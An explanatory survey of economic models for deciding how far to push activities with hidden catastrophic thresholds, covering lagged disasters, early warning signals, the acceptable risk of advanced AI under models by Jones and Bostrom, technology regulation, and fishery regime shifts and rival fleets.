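Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden's Covid-19 policies were lenient while Finland's and Norway's were strict. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that nobody could contain the virus, which they interpret as belief in a high legacy. They attribute belief in a low legacy to Finland and Norway. Sweden's policy fits the first theorem fairly well. The strict Finnish and Norwegian policies are harder to reconcile with the theorems, because a low legacy in the first theorem leads a planner to stop earlier but never to retreat, and the second theorem prescribes a strict lockdown when the legacy is high. Different views about whether a lockdown would reduce the damage could explain the contrast just as well.

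The two theorems show that "it may already be too late" is a poor guide to policy by itself. A fast recent advance raises the legacy in both cases, but it justifies going further in one and pulling back in the other. To tell the cases apart, a planner has to estimate how much a lower level would reduce the harm once disaster strikes. The rule without delays does not depend on this estimate.

### Danger that builds up after the level stops rising

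Delay can also come before the crossing. In *Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020), the danger depends on a second quantity that lags behind the first. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019) gives a climate example in which higher temperatures put stress on the environment. The stress accumulates, and it may cross the unknown threshold and cause a catastrophe even after the temperature has stopped rising.

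In a simplified version, suppose stress moves a tenth of the remaining way toward the current temperature each year. Warming then jumps from 1°C to 2°C, and people hold it there. After ten years, stress has reached the equivalent of about 1.65°C. If no catastrophe has occurred, the threshold must be above 1.65°C, because in this model catastrophe follows immediately when stress crosses the threshold. But stress is still rising, so staying at 2°C could still cause a catastrophe.

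A retreat can achieve more here than in Liski and Salanié's model. If people bring warming down to 1.65°C at that moment, stress stops rising and they avoid every threshold between 1.65°C and 2°C. In their model, a planner who has been to 2°C has already triggered any disaster with a threshold below that, and can only reduce the damage. Both kinds of delay look like a period of calm after an advance, but the case for retreating during the calm is much stronger if the crossing has not happened yet.

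Including inertia also answers Diekert's criticism that hazard-rate models make disaster certain eventually. Crépin and Nævdal find that the probability of a catastrophe ever occurring can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the best policy can depend on the path taken. In their 2017 working paper, *Inertia in risk; improving economic models of catastrophes*, they warn that models without such lags in risk could give seriously flawed advice where lags matter.

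### Successors who do not know the past

A planner needs a history of past levels to calculate the legacy, but governments and managers change, and records get lost. Louise Guillouet and David Martimort have studied what happens when that history is missing. In their model, crossing an unknown threshold starts a constant chance of catastrophe per unit of time, which works like Liski and Salanié's random delay. However, the level can only rise, and the size of the loss does not depend on the level. Someone who is sure that the threshold has been crossed therefore has no reason to hold back.

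In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) calculate the best plan for a planner who believes there is a 90% chance that the threshold is at 0, and so was already crossed at the start, and a 10% chance that it is at 10. A planner who ignored the future would add 2 units per period. The best plan starts at 1.85, compared with 0.59 for a planner who knows that the threshold is at 10. Once the threshold is crossed, disaster arrives at a rate of 1 per period, so each period of survival makes it less likely that the threshold has been crossed. After about five periods without disaster, that probability has dropped to 6%, and the uncertain planner advances more slowly than the informed one.

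Decision makers make different mistakes depending on how much they know about the past. An earlier version of the paper, by Guillouet and Martimort (2024), has a series of decision makers who each act for a moment and see only the current level. If one rushes ahead, the successors do not notice. They assume that everyone before them moved at the usual pace, so they remain confident that the threshold is still ahead and continue to act cautiously. If they knew about the rush, they would become more fatalistic and advance faster.

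This removes one of the current decision maker's reasons to advance, and every decision maker in the series moves more slowly than the best plan requires. Slow progress makes it less likely that anyone has crossed the threshold, which justifies further caution. Guillouet and Martimort offer this as a foundation for the *precautionary principle*, the rule that people should hold back from actions whose consequences they do not know. In their simulations, the excess caution does little harm. The result also depends on successors being unable to infer from the date that someone rushed. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer mentions the result.

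In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), by contrast, each new office-holder starts with the same belief about the threshold and ignores the earlier years without disaster. Office-holders therefore overestimate the chance that the threshold has already been crossed, and tend to advance too fast early on. A temporary cap on early actions then makes society better off, at least when the later of the two possible thresholds is either near enough or far enough away. If office-holders are too optimistic, a minimum level of activity may help instead.

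The argument for the cap therefore depends on fatalism. If a lower level would reduce the damage, as in Liski and Salanié's second theorem, office-holders who overestimated the legacy would presumably retreat too much, and a cap would not correct this. Better records would help in either case, because successors could work out how fast the level rose and how long it has been quiet since.

### Signs that arrive before the threshold

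So far the planner's only evidence has been survival. Some natural systems also change measurably as they approach a threshold, which scientists who study them usually call a tipping point. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes the best-known sign, *critical slowing down*. As a system nears certain tipping points, the forces that return it to its normal state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

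An observer can look for slower recovery without disturbing the system. Suppose a lake keeps a fraction k of any disturbance from one month to the next, and every month brings a new random disturbance with a variance of 1. The variance of the lake's condition is then 1/(1 − k²). If the lake recovers half the way each month, k is 0.5 and the variance is 1.3. If it recovers only a tenth of the way, k is 0.9 and the variance is 5.3. As recovery slows, successive measurements also become more alike, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation.

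A reliable sign of this kind would change the earlier conclusions about step size. In the reservoir example, going from 40 to 50 carried a 17% risk, and smaller steps did not reduce it. Suppose the users have a sensor that gives an alarm 80% of the time if the threshold is within the next 10 units, and 20% of the time if it is not. An alarm then raises the estimated risk of the step to 44%, and silence lowers it to 5%, so the users would benefit from stopping to check before each step. With a worse sensor that gives an alarm 50% of the time if the threshold is that close and 40% of the time if it is not, an alarm raises the estimate only to 20% and silence lowers it only to 14%, which would rarely change a decision.

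Natural warning signs can fail to appear for several known reasons. Critical slowing down is a feature of tipping points where the normal state loses stability. In other cases the state stays stable, but a large random fluctuation pushes the system out of it, and *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that shifts can happen with no detectable warning. Even when a system loses stability, the signs may come too late to use. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) examines three simple systems with several interacting variables and finds that the usual indicators may emerge only very close to the tipping point.

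Observers can also measure the wrong variable. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a variable gives a warning only if it closely reflects the particular pattern of change that is losing stability. In linked systems, where one system's tipping can set off another's, *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes cases in which a warning is possible for the first system but not for the second.

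False alarms are just as much of a problem. *Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) shows that systems whose parts affect each other unequally can go through spells of apparent instability although they are stable in the long run. These spells produce the full set of warning signs, including slower recovery and higher variance, and can occur well before any real tipping point. The evidence comes from mathematics, simulations and recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures. Random disturbances that are correlated over time can also look like slower recovery. Someone who searches through many climate variables will probably find a few that show slower recovery by chance. *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points* (2024) raises this risk for historical data.

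Early warning signs have a mixed record in the field. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that this sign was of no practical use for predicting the collapse of honey bee colonies. It cites one earlier study that found a lake flickered between two states before it became overloaded with nutrients, another that found warning signs had limited applicability to lake data, and a third that concerns false predictions of abrupt sea ice loss. Success in explaining past collapses is weak evidence, because researchers can choose the variables, filters and alarm levels that would have worked. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* cautions that methods tuned in this way may give both false and missed alarms for future events.

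On present evidence, these signs are closer to the worse of the two sensors, at least for a system that nobody has seen collapse. An alarm can justify pausing to investigate, but the absence of one is a poor reason to take a step that would otherwise be too risky. Moving slowly helps somewhat. *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points* identifies short records and a fast-changing environment as two reasons a warning gets lost among other fluctuations. A planner who rushes therefore has less chance of noticing the threshold before crossing it, in addition to having a larger legacy.

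## How much danger a planner would accept for advanced AI

### Growth against the value of a year of life

A planner with no rivals could apply the earlier stopping rule to AI, but would first have to weigh human lives against income. The economist Charles Jones does this in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. After T years of use, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

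Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever. T therefore measures how far the planner advances AI, and δ is the hazard per unit of advance. Stopping ends the danger completely, as it does when the location of a hidden threshold follows an exponential distribution.

Let u(c) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of life with consumption c, with death counting as zero. One more year of AI use costs δ × u(c) in expected lives and gains g × c × u′(c) from growth. The planner should go on as long as

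g/δ > v(c), where v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c)).

The right-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6 today. Population size and the discount rate affect both sides equally, so they cancel.

If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% hazard, g/δ is 10, and the planner should continue until rising consumption has raised v from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. When it equals 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With today's consumption set to 1, u and v both equal 6 + ln c. v reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times today's level, and the risk of extinction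 over that period is 33%.

With a relative risk aversion of 2, u is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. This planner is much more careful than one with log utility because life today already provides 6 of a possible 7 units of well-being. Even infinite wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, whereas log utility has no upper limit.

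Jones calls the 1% hazard "completely made up" and also tries 2%. At 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is less than 6, so neither planner should use the AI at all. The table uses the same formulas for his two hazards and three others.

| Hazard per year of use | Total risk accepted with log utility | Total risk accepted with relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5% | 10% | 1% |
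| 1% | 33% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 3% |

With log utility, the planner accepts more total risk when AI is safer per year, because using it for much longer is then worthwhile. The more risk-averse planner never accepts a total risk above about 5.4%, whatever the hazard.

### Why longer lives change the answer

AI might also help people live longer. In Jones's second model, the planner chooses once between an ordinary future, with 2% growth and a 1% yearly death rate, and adopting AI that brings 10% growth but might kill everyone when it is adopted. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the planner should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%.

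In the units used above, and with Jones's discount rate, the ordinary future is worth 325. Faster growth raises this only to 342, because well-being is already near its upper limit. Halving the death rate as well raises it to 458, because lifespan has no such limit. Infinite consumption from the first day, without longer lives, would justify a risk of only 7.1%.

Caring more about the future can therefore make the planner either more or less cautious. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI left the death rate unchanged, but rose from 30% to 91% if AI halved it. The 91% figure is partly due to the assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster. But even with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, he finds that doubling lifespans would justify a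 risk of up to 50%.

These results assume that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a random tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, which could lower the limits. The model also counts the entire fall in the death rate as a benefit of AI, including any part that ordinary medicine would have achieved without it.

### Buying safety with growth

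A planner can also pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of output each year, if the spending worked well enough. Jones then built a model to check this estimate. In most cases, it was worth spending at least 1% of output a year, even with no weight on future generations.

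Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this willingness to pay for safety in an argument for faster growth. They begin with state risk, where each level of technology has its own annual hazard. Suppose a society must pass through a range of technologies with a hazard of 1% a year, and everything beyond this range is safe. The society survives with probability 61% if the passage takes 50 years, and 78% if it takes 25.

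In general, the chance of long-term survival is e^(−X), where X is the sum, over all levels, of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. A temporary burst of growth shortens that time and so lowers X. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without the burst.

This argument gives no reason to expect that later technologies will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by letting a planner give up some consumption for safety. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, then consumption is Ax and the hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is larger than α. If α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology while x stays the same doubles the hazard. But if people keep their consumption where it was, x falls by half, and so does the hazard.

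A poor society has good reason to accept the extra danger, because it badly needs the consumption. As it grows richer, further consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it spends more on safety. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the hazard first rises and then falls toward zero. This pattern has been called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. The prospect of faster growth later also makes the planner more careful now, because there is more to lose.

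The result applies when growth speeds up all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve at a fixed pace while risky technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. Faster progress in AI capability alone resembles this counterexample, unless AI also speeds up safety work. Saving time also does not reduce the risk from a hidden threshold.

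### The cost of waiting for people now alive

Most people alive today will die within decades if nothing changes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when these people would want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

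Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch of advanced AI would cure aging and raise this to 1,400. Under these assumptions, an immediate launch increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the risk must be below 33%.

The planner may do better to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one, and λ the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's assumptions imply that the planner should launch once the risk is no higher than

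(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, λ is about 0.105 and the limit is 19%. At that point, another year's work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about one person in forty would die before the launch. The table combines these limits with waiting times that Bostrom calculated.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is no higher than | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
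|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow safety progress can make an earlier launch better, because waiting then reduces the risk only slightly. The best date also differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula puts the highest acceptable risk at 48% for someone with 10 years left to live and 13% for someone with 60.

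Other assumptions can make the best launch date earlier or later. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, discounting later years of life at 3% changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

Bostrom advises moving fast and then pausing because he expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one of his cases, the system is five years away, and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the work cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the following year, and less after that. A planner facing a starting risk of 20% or 50% would skip the five-year wait if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. The pause roughly halves the risk, so a planner who started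 at 50% still launches with about a 26% chance of killing everyone.

He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A pause could come too early, drive the work into secret programs or become permanent.

### Objections and replies

The premise that only people now alive count drew the most criticism in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A commenter called habryka argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, many people want their children to flourish and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this person-affecting view as the whole of ethics but thinks it deserves some weight. He also argued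 that concern for children favors waiting while concern for aging parents favors speed, and that governments in practice put current citizens far ahead of future generations.

Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. The preference for an early launch therefore depends on giving future generations almost no weight.

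Bostrom's simplest model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people for the benefit of the rest. One critic found this equivalence abhorrent. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. Others pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to enslave everyone else. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of healthy life are good, the 97% limit would drop to 49%.

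Several commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only hope of a longer life, when ordinary medicine or freezing bodies for later revival might also work. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but noted that few people choose to be frozen and that longevity research has been slow. In his model, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. He does not estimate how likely such a fall is, so we cannot tell from the model which pause is the better guide.

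Another objection was that the planner would postpone the launch forever, because each year's population would again want to wait. In the basic model, the planner does eventually launch, because the highest risk the planner will accept stays the same and safety work eventually brings the actual risk below it. Bostrom notes that the launch could be postponed forever if people kept giving extra weight to the immediate danger.

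### Rules for a regulator who knows less than the developer

The planner so far has both understood the danger and controlled the technology. A regulator usually has to rely on a developer who knows more and wants to go further. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a technology that may be either beneficial or harmful. The regulator and the developer start with the same belief about which it is. The developer privately learns more as the work advances, and the regulator does not know what the developer might learn or how quickly.

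The best rule for the worst case is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on research, and a hard upper limit on development. Below the limit, the developer can respond freely to bad news. Since the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, any news that makes the developer stop would also make the regulator want to stop. At the limit, the developer must stop regardless of what it believes.

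A tax that rises steadily with development does not give the same protection. Suppose the developer needs to be 60% sure the technology is safe to take the next step and 70% sure to take the one after, while the regulator would want 80% and then 90%. If each step without a disaster raises the developer's confidence just enough to continue, it will keep going at confidence levels the regulator considers too low. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this *weak optimism* and show that the regulator's losses from it can grow without bound. They consider it likely when the harm would be sudden and extreme, because confidence then keeps rising as long as no disaster happens.

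The limit can change only in response to what the regulator learns. The guarantee holds however the developer's beliefs develop from the shared starting point. It does not cover a badly wrong starting point, so a regulator who initially underestimates the technology's danger can still set the limit too high.

### Values and hazards

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the exact danger. Two planners who both put the hazard at 1% per year of use can accept total risks of 33% and 4%, only because they value extra wealth differently. Whether future generations count is also a question of values. To maximize humanity's chance of survival, a planner would replace the yearly death rate in Bostrom's problem with the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Bostrom credits this version of the problem to Binder (2021). If the risk from AI starts at 20%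 and falls by 10% a year, a planner who puts the chance of destruction from other causes at 0.1% a year should wait 29 years instead of 8 months.

Better evidence could settle other disagreements. Planners who want the same thing can still disagree about how long to wait, and one who thinks that other causes pose a 1% yearly risk to humanity should wait only about 8 years. Evidence could also settle how fast safety work reduces the risk and whether any danger remains after people stop advancing. It can even make a difference in values irrelevant. Both planners in Jones's first model refuse to begin if the hazard is above about 1.7% per year of use.

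Whether AI would lengthen lives, and whether medicine could do so without it, are factual questions that matter about as much as the hazard, because Jones's more cautious planner would accept a 29% risk instead of 5% if AI halved the death rate.

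## Fisheries: when the risk of collapse makes harvesting more or less careful

### A stock that grows back

In a fishery, the danger rises as the stock falls. Each year the fish grow and breed, the boats take their harvest, and the fish left in the sea become the stock for the following year. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed, and also when the sea is so full that they compete for food. A common formula with both features is

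G(s) = g × s × (1 − s/K),

where G is yearly growth and s is the stock. K is the *carrying capacity*, the largest stock the sea can support, and g is the *intrinsic growth rate*, the rate at which a very small stock grows. With K = 100 and g = 0.5, growth peaks at 12.5 a year when the stock is 50.

A *regime shift* is a lasting change in how a fishery behaves, such as a collapse of the stock or a permanent fall in its growth. Most fishery models use the hazard-rate approach, so a fleet that has fished the stock down to 30 without harm has not learned that 30 is safe. But if the hazard depends on the stock, the fleet can reduce the danger by letting the fish recover.

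### Protect the fish or take them first

Suppose fish sell at a fixed price of 1 and the planner discounts the future at a rate r. With no risk of collapse, leaving another fish in the sea is worthwhile if the growth it adds each year is worth more than the interest on its price. The planner therefore holds the stock s at the level where G′(s) = r, with G(s) being the stock's yearly growth. If r = 5%, that level is 45, which allows a harvest of 12.4 a year.

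Now let λ(s) be the hazard per year and V₂(s) the value of the fishery after a regime shift. Holding the stock at s is worth (G + λV₂)/(r + λ), since the planner harvests the growth until the shift comes and then has V₂. The planner should leave fish in the sea until one more would add exactly 1 to this value, which is what it would fetch today. This gives

G′ = r + λ(1 − V₂′) + λ′(G − rV₂)/(r + λ).

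The term λ(1 − V₂′) is the expected loss on a fish left in the sea, because a shift would reduce its value from 1 to V₂′. This loss is a reason to catch the fish before a shift happens. If a larger stock lowers the hazard, the last term is negative and is a reason to leave the fish in the sea.

In 2011, Stephen Polasky, Aart de Zeeuw and Florian Wagener classified the possible cases by whether harvesting affects the hazard and by what the shift does. *Essays on Natural Resources Management with Potential Regime Shift* (Ren, 2014) reviews their results and earlier ones on collapse. The table applies the rule above to an example in which the hazard is 5% a year at a stock of 45. If there were no risk of a shift, the planner would leave a stock of 45 in every case.

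| What the shift does | Stock to leave if the hazard is 5% at any stock | If each extra unit of stock cuts the hazard by 0.02 percentage points | If each extra unit cuts it by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys the stock | 40 | 42 | 55 |
| Halves the intrinsic growth rate | 45 | 46 | 51 |

If the shift destroys the stock and harvesting has no effect on the hazard, V₂ is zero and the rule becomes G′ = r + λ. The planner fishes the stock down to 40, as if the discount rate were 10%. A landowner who cannot prevent forest fires has the same reason to cut timber early.

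When the shift would destroy the stock but a larger stock makes it less likely, the risk of losing the fish encourages harvesting, while the chance to reduce that risk encourages conservation. In this example, the two effects cancel when each extra unit of stock cuts the hazard by 0.04 points. If each unit cuts it by more, the planner leaves more fish than if there were no danger. Raising the stock from 45 to 55 keeps the long-run harvest at 12.4 a year, so the planner gives up only the sale of those 10 units of fish.

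If harvesting does not affect the hazard, the risk of a shift that only slows growth does not change how much the planner should harvest beforehand. As soon as growth slows, the planner can sell any surplus fish at the usual price, so V₂′ is 1 and the fish left in the sea have lost none of their sale value. The planner is much worse off, because the best steady harvest drops from 12.4 to 6, but fishing more or less before the shift would not help. If a larger stock lowers the hazard, only the protective force remains, and the planner always leaves more fish in the sea.

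A planner who believes that collapse will come regardless of fishing should fish more, while one who believes that fishing causes collapse may need to fish less. The two could choose opposite policies even if they agree that the hazard today is 5%.

### When scarce fish are worth more

A fixed price is a strong assumption for a community that lives on its catch. Ren and Polasky (2014), in *The optimal management of renewable resources under the risk of potential regime shift*, instead assume that each extra fish adds less well-being than the one before, by an amount that depends on relative risk aversion, γ. In their model, a regime shift slows the stock's growth, and three effects influence how much the planner harvests.

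The *risk reduction effect* is the protective force described earlier. The *consumption smoothing effect* is a new reason to save fish, because smaller catches after the shift will make each fish worth more. The *investment effect* favors fishing harder, because a fish left in the sea will produce fewer new fish once growth has slowed.

A two-year version of the model shows how they combine. Suppose that next year's fish are a fixed multiple of the stock left this year, that a shift would slightly reduce the multiple, and that everyone then eats whatever there is. The condition in Ren's thesis for leaving fewer fish than without the danger becomes

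γ + θ < 1,

where θ is the percentage by which the hazard falls when the stock rises by 1%. If harvesting does not affect the hazard, θ is zero. A planner with log utility (γ = 1) then ignores the danger, and one with γ = 2 saves more fish even though saving them cannot prevent the shift.

A planner with γ close to zero fishes harder under this rule, although a fixed price led to no change in the earlier example. The results differ because fish in the two-year model must live through a season of slower growth before anyone can catch them, whereas the earlier planner could sell them as soon as the shift came.

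Ren and Polasky also simulated a fishery with no end date. They used a discount factor of 0.98, a carrying capacity of 100 and intrinsic growth rates of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. The hazard was 10% a year at the stock the planner would otherwise hold, and a shift cut either the intrinsic growth rate or the carrying capacity by 5%. In the most sensitive case, a 1% larger stock lowered the hazard by about 2%.

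When the growth rate was at risk, the planner nearly always left more fish. The exception was the slowest-growing stock when harvesting did not affect the hazard and γ was below about 0.4. When the carrying capacity was at risk, fishing harder was often best for γ below 2, particularly if the stock grew slowly and the hazard depended little on the stock's size.

The two shifts differ because they change the best stock by different amounts. With g = 0.2, a 5% fall in carrying capacity lowers the best stock by 5%, while a 5% fall in the growth rate lowers it by only 0.6%. A planner who expects the sea to support fewer fish will soon have a surplus, and can start removing it early. In one such simulation, with g = 0.05 and γ = 1, the planner fished harder even though this pushed the hazard above 10% a year.

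The estimates of household behavior that Ren cites correspond to values of γ from about 0.4 to 3.3. Depending on where γ falls in that range, a risk to the carrying capacity can lead to either harder or more careful fishing, so knowing the biology perfectly would not be enough to determine which.

### Rival fleets

In 1980, David Levhari and Leonard Mirman published the Great Fish War, a model of several fleets fishing the same stock. The stock is measured so that an unfished sea holds 1. If the fleets leave an amount z, next year's stock is z^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and a higher α means weaker regrowth. Each fleet has log utility from its own catch.

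With α = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95, a planner takes 52.5% of the stock each year. Two rival fleets take 69% between them, because each knows that the other will catch part of what it leaves. The stock settles at 31% of its unfished level with two fleets, compared with 47.5% under the planner.

Fesselmeyer and Santugini (2013), in *Strategic exploitation of a common resource under environmental risk*, added an event that fishing cannot influence, such as a change in ocean currents. The event may weaken regrowth or reduce the quality of the fish. The table applies the formulas from their working paper (2009) to the two fleets above, assuming a 10% chance of the event each year.

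| Possible event | Share the planner takes | Share the rivals take | Rivals' share divided by planner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 68.9% | 1.31 |
| Regrowth weakens (α rises from 0.5 to 0.7) | 47.8% | 64.7% | 1.35 |
| Fish lose half their value | 54.8% | 70.8% | 1.29 |

The competing fleets respond in the same direction as the planner, but less strongly. When regrowth is at risk, they fish less, but each fleet still saves too few fish because the others share the benefit, so the ratio of their catch to the planner's rises. When the quality of the fish is at risk, that ratio falls, but only because the planner has more room to increase the catch. If one event did both kinds of damage, the fleets in this example would fish less unless the fish lost more than 54% of their value.

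The fleets' cautious response to weaker regrowth depends on the formula used for regrowth. A higher α reduces next year's stock, but it also makes that stock more sensitive to how many fish the fleets leave, so they have more reason to leave fish. If the event instead cut next year's stock by the same percentage however many fish they left, the consumption smoothing and investment effects would cancel under log utility, and the fleets would not change their catch.

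Hiroaki Sakamoto examined both kinds of hazard in the working paper *A Dynamic Common-property Resource Problem with Potential Regime Shifts* (2013) and the published article *Dynamic resource management under the risk of regime shifts* (2014). In the working paper, users value living fish as well as the catch. Suppose two users give the catch a weight of a quarter, the stock grows by 2% a year before harvesting and the discount rate is 5%. Sakamoto's formulas imply that the users should take a total of 1% of the stock a year, but that as rivals they take 3%. The stock therefore shrinks by 1% a year instead of growing by 1%.

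If there is also a 5% yearly chance of a shift that would halve the value of the resource, whatever the size of the stock, the rivals behave as if the discount rate were 7.5% and take 5.5% a year. Sakamoto's users fish more even if the shift only slows growth, whereas Fesselmeyer and Santugini's fleets fish less. In Sakamoto's model, the value of the resource is proportional to the stock, so a fish is not worth more when fish are scarce. The consumption smoothing effect is therefore missing, and the investment effect determines the outcome.

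When the hazard falls as the stock grows, Sakamoto finds that rivals harvest a smaller share of the stock the larger it is. Above some stock level, they take less than they would if there were no danger. The theorem guarantees this caution only when fish are plentiful, and the share taken rises as the stock declines. A regime shift can also turn a growing stock into a shrinking one, which Sakamoto calls a resource-depletion trap. Rivals may therefore become less careful as collapse gets closer.

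In Diekert's game, several users share one unknown threshold and learn about where it lies, which none of these fleets does.

### When the danger brings fleets together

A *coalition* is a group of fleets that choose their catches to benefit the whole group. It is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the Great Fish War, large coalitions are hard to keep together even though everyone would benefit from them.

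Suppose three fleets cooperate, with α and the discount factor as before. Each steadily catches 8.3% of the unfished stock per year. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the stock falls from 47.5% to 31% of its unfished level. The fleet that leaves still does better, with a catch of 10.7%, while the other two get 5.4% each. If fleets decide once and for all whether to join, no coalition of more than two is stable in this game, whatever the values of α and the discount factor.

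A risk of collapse can deter a fleet from deserting the coalition. Suppose the fishery is safe at the higher stock but has some chance of disappearing each year at the lower one. If the fleet values catches in proportion to their size, an annual risk of about 1.5% would cancel the 29% gain in steady catch from deserting. The risk needed to keep the fleet in the coalition is somewhat higher, because a deserter would also get some large catches while the stock was falling.

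Miller and Nkuiya (2016), in *Coalition formation in fisheries with potential regime shift*, find that a hazard that depends on harvesting can sustain coalitions of more than two fleets. In some cases all the fleets cooperate and achieve the planner's outcome. This holds for shifts that slow growth and for shifts that destroy the stock.

If harvesting does not affect the hazard, a threat of slower growth may enlarge the coalition, and under some conditions its members then fish less while the outsiders fish more. A threat of total collapse may instead break up the coalition, after which the former members fish harder and the outsiders fish less. This is probably because the benefits of cooperation come in later years, which matter less when the whole stock may be gone by then.

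Miller and Nkuiya also find that coalitions can be smaller when the potential shift is more severe. Fleets that hear only how terrible a collapse would be may become less willing to cooperate, so they also need to believe that their own restraint makes it less likely. Li and colleagues describe a similar case on shared grazing land, where rivalry between cattle owners can lead to overgrazing but can also make them overly cautious about avoiding a regime shift.

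### What the collapse of the northern cod can show

Ren recounts that the economy of Newfoundland, Canada, relied on offshore cod for hundreds of years. Modern fishing vessels brought a boom in the mid-twentieth century, but the stock suddenly collapsed in 1992. About 40,000 people lost their jobs, and the local population fell by 10% over the next decade. Diekert lists Canadian cod among the ecosystems that can collapse from overuse.

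Steady overfishing can cause a sudden collapse that looks like the crossing of a threshold, even if nothing in the stock's biology changes abruptly. The stock from the start of this section can grow by at most 12.5 a year. If boats catch 13 every year, the stock takes 31 years to fall from 60 to 40, but only 12 more to fall from 40 to nothing, and it loses the last 20 units in two and a half years. The decline speeds up because the catch stays the same while growth shrinks with the stock.

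A fixed quota can even create a threshold of its own. With a yearly catch of 12, this stock recovers toward 60 if it is above 40 and collapses if it is below. Managers can move that threshold by changing the quota, so a stock of 30 would still recover if they stopped all fishing in time.

A threshold in the fish population itself is harder to escape. Some species need a minimum number of individuals to find mates, and below that number the population shrinks even without fishing. Biologists call a lower growth rate at low numbers *depensation*. Li and colleagues credit Colin Clark with showing in 1974 that depensation can make a fishery collapse, perhaps irreversibly, once fishing effort passes a critical level.

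Every model in this section also assumes that the planner or the fleets know the size of the stock. Real managers have to estimate it from surveys and catches. If they aim to take 20% of the example stock each year, it should settle at 60. If their estimate is always twice the true number, they will take 40% and the stock will settle at 20. If their estimate is always two and a half times the true number, the stock will disappear.

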